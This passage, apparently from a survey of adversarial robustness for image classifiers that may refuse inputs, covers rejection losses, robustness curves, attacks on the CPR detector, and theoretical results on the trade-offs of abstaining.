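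Chen and colleagues put a price on refusing altered inputs with a *rejection loss*. It is a number between 0 and 1 that stays the same or falls as the change gets larger, since small changes should be easy to handle and large ones may leave no good answer. They use two kinds. If r is the size of the change:

- The step loss is 1 when r is at most α₀ε, and 0 beyond that.
- The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)^t, which falls gradually from 1 to 0.

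An accepted mistake always has a loss of 1. The *total robust loss* is the highest loss the attacker can cause on each example, averaged over all examples.

Different users will want different losses, so Chen and colleagues also define a *robustness curve* that doesn't depend on the choice. For each α between 0 and 1, it plots the share of examples that are not errors. An example counts as an error if the system refuses or mislabels some input within αε of it, or accepts a wrong label anywhere within ε. At α = 0, the error rate is robust error with detection. At α = 1, every refusal within ε counts as an error, which gives ordinary robust error.

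Suppose a test has ten examples:

- On one, the attacker can cause an accepted mistake.
- On another, the system refuses the original.
- On two, it can be made to refuse with a change of 0.1ε, but not less.
- On the other six, this takes a change of 0.5ε.

The robustness curve starts at 80%, drops to 60% at α = 0.1 and reaches zero at α = 0.5. With a step loss that penalises refusals only up to 0.05ε, the total robust loss is 0.2. With a ramp loss and t = 1, the first two examples have a loss of 1 each, the next two 0.9 each and the last six 0.5 each, for an average of 0.68.

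One can get the same number from the curve alone. If s(α) is the error at α and ℓ is the rejection loss, Lemma 1 of the paper gives

total robust loss = −∫₀¹ s(α) dℓ(αε).

For the ramp loss with t = 1, this is the area under the error curve, which is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.68. A tester who publishes the curve therefore lets each reader apply their own penalty for refusals.

### Attacking a rejector that checks nearby images

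Chen and colleagues also built a defence called CPR, a fast approximation of the detector in Theorem 5. For each incoming image, CPR runs a short PGD attack on an adversarially trained classifier to look for a nearby image with a different label. If the attack finds one, CPR refuses the incoming image. On CIFAR-10, the search covers changes of up to 0.0055, or about 1.4 brightness levels out of 255. At that radius, CPR refuses about 5% of the unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly.

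A tester needs two kinds of attack to measure the robustness curve. An *inner* attack searches within αε of the original image for an image that the system rejects. An *outer* attack searches within ε for one that it accepts and mislabels. Against CPR, the main inner attack lowers the classifier's confidence, because CPR's own search will then probably find another label and cause a rejection. The strongest outer attack looks for an image that gets the same wrong label, with high confidence, both before and after CPR's search. CPR's search has no simple derivative, so the attack uses an approximate one. Chen and colleagues ran all the attacks on each image and counted a failure if any of them succeeded.

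The outer attack made a clear difference. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, one version of CPR had 71.1% robust accuracy with detection under AutoAttack, the standard suite, but 62.9% under the attack designed for CPR. Testing with AutoAttack alone would have overstated the result by about 8 points.

The table shows the share of 1,000 test images on which each system failed. All the classifiers except CCAT's had standard adversarial training, with limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

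| Images and largest change | System | Failures when refusing altered images is free | Failures when refusals within 5% of the limit count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | CCAT | 24.5% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Confidence threshold | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | CPR | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CCAT | 72.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CPR | 43.3% | 43.3% |
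| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Confidence threshold | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CPR | 82.9% | 82.9% |

CCAT looks far weaker here than in its own paper, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their stronger attacks. CPR beat the other systems in both columns, and its score barely changed when rejecting slightly perturbed inputs counted as an error. It also passes Tramèr's check, because its 56.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier with 56.7% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is below the 79% that ordinary methods had already reached.

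But the gains on CIFAR-10 are modest. CPR still failed on more than 40% of images at 8/255 and more than 80% at 16/255. A larger search radius would reduce accepted mistakes but make CPR reject more images, including unaltered ones.

On MNIST, CPR depends heavily on refusing large changes. With another training method, TRADES, and a perturbation limit of 0.3, its robust accuracy was about 96% when refusing an altered digit did not count as an error, but at most 0.4% when every refusal did. Under a ramp loss with t = 2, a plain confidence threshold on the same kind of classifier beat CPR, with a loss of 0.075 against 0.130. Someone who needs an answer for every digit would be better off with the threshold.

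### The case for refusing

In many settings, a refusal does far less harm than a mistake. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) mentions a diagnostic system that asks for further tests and a self-driving car that stops or hands control to a person. Chen and colleagues also use a self-driving car, but as an example of a harmful refusal. The two views are compatible, since a car that reasonably stops once for a strange object still shouldn't stop at every slightly dirty sign.

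Laidlaw and Feizi also calculated what a system gains by refusing every input within a distance γ of the classifier's decision boundary. Let F(r) be the classifier's robust error at distance r before it can refuse anything. With the rule, the share of ordinary inputs that the system refuses or gets wrong is F(γ). The share on which an attacker can cause an accepted mistake is at most F(ε − γ). For a classifier whose robust error is 8% at distance 0, 12% at ε/4, 20% at ε/2, 30% at 3ε/4 and 45% at ε, the results are:

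| Refuse within | Ordinary inputs refused or wrong | Inputs with an accepted mistake under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never refuse) | 8% | 45% |
| ε/4 | 12% | at most 30% |
| ε/2 | 20% | at most 20% |

The last row shows the detector that Tramèr later used in Theorem 5. The middle row may suit many users better, because it removes at least a third of the accepted mistakes while lowering ordinary accuracy by 4 percentage points.

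Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues extends this calculation to refusals that have a cost. For two classes, a system that refuses within δε of the boundary has an error at α of at most F(ε′), where

ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

The first term covers refusals. If the system refuses an input within αε of the original, another input within δε of the refused one has a different label. The two labels can't both be right, so the classifier makes a mistake within (α + δ)ε. The second term covers accepted mistakes. An accepted input is more than δε from the boundary, so moving it δε back towards the original doesn't change its wrong label.

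With the numbers in the table and δ = 1/4, the bound is 30% for every α up to 1/2. The system therefore fails on at most 30% of examples, even if refusing any change up to half the limit counts as a failure. The classifier without refusals fails on 45%. This advantage disappears if refusing larger changes also counts as a failure. The bound is 45% at α = 3/4, and at α = 1 it is the robust error at 1.25ε, which may be higher. Chen and colleagues proved that no general bound of this form can be better, so a user who can't accept refusals of large changes has no guaranteed gain.

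The gains also depend on how well the rejector recognises mistakes. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues point out that an adversarially trained classifier gets more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images right, so a rejector should look for mistakes instead of alterations. In one test under PGD, accuracy rose from 53.6% with no refusals to 57.2% on the accepted images when a confidence threshold refused at most 5% of the correct answers. A rejector given the probability of the true label would have raised it to 88.8%. In a stronger version of the test, the rejector that Pang and colleagues trained to estimate that probability gained about one point over plain confidence, so it missed most of the possible gain.

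Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) make the strongest theoretical argument for refusing in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*. They studied an attacker who alters a network's internal features, the numbers the network computes from an image. The attacker can move the features any distance, but only along a random direction or within a random subspace.

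No classifier that labels every input can resist this attacker. Such a classifier must label every point in a very large ball around the data in feature space, so at least one class fills no more than half of the ball. Moving in a random direction from an example of that class then reaches a different label with probability close to one half or higher. Balcan and colleagues proved that this holds for almost all examples of the class, however well separated the classes are.

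A simple system that can refuse does much better. It finds the nearest training example and copies its label if the distance is below a threshold τ; otherwise, it refuses. To cause an accepted mistake, the attacker has to pass within τ of a training example from another class, and a random direction in a space with many dimensions is very unlikely to do so. With m training examples, the probability is at most

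m · (cτ / (r√(1 − n₃/n₂)))^(n₂ − n₃),

where r is the distance to the nearest training example of another class, n₂ is the number of features, n₃ is the dimension of the attacker's subspace and c is a constant. The bound holds when τ is small compared with r. If the fraction in brackets is one half and there are 50,000 training examples, an attacker with a single direction succeeds with probability below one in ten million when there are 41 features. With 11 features, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

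This doesn't contradict Tramèr's result, because the attacker isn't limited to a ball of fixed size, so there is no distance to halve. A defender who doesn't know the direction of the attack also can't search back along it. But the guarantee depends entirely on not counting refusals as errors. The attacker can always make the system refuse by pushing the features far enough from the training examples, so in the terms of Chen and colleagues, the system would fail on every example if all refusals counted as errors.

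*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that making a classifier more robust through refusals worsens its ordinary performance. The proof holds a two-class classifier's decision boundary fixed and enlarges the region in which it refuses. Ordinary error, which includes refusals, rises by the share of ordinary inputs that fall in the added region and that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Error under attack, which excludes refusals, falls by the share of attacked inputs that fall there and that it would have mislabelled. The paper reports the same trade-off in four classifiers of MNIST digits.

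The trade-off follows almost directly from the definitions, because one kind of error counts refusals and the other does not. But ordinary error doesn't rise if the added refusal region contains no ordinary inputs, as in an empty gap between two classes. The theorem also assumes a fixed boundary, so it doesn't rule out a different classifier that is better on both measures. Al Makdah and colleagues leave open whether adjusting the boundary and the refusal region together would improve the trade-off.

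How readily a classifier should refuse inputs depends partly on how common attacks are. Yun and colleagues tested their detector on ordinary images and on images altered by a simple one-step attack that was not designed to evade the detector, counting refusals of attacked images as successes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the system handled 91.8% of ordinary images and 71.4% of attacked ones correctly. At 10%, it handled 84.6% and 97.3% correctly. The higher rate gives better overall results only if attackers have altered more than about 22% of incoming images.
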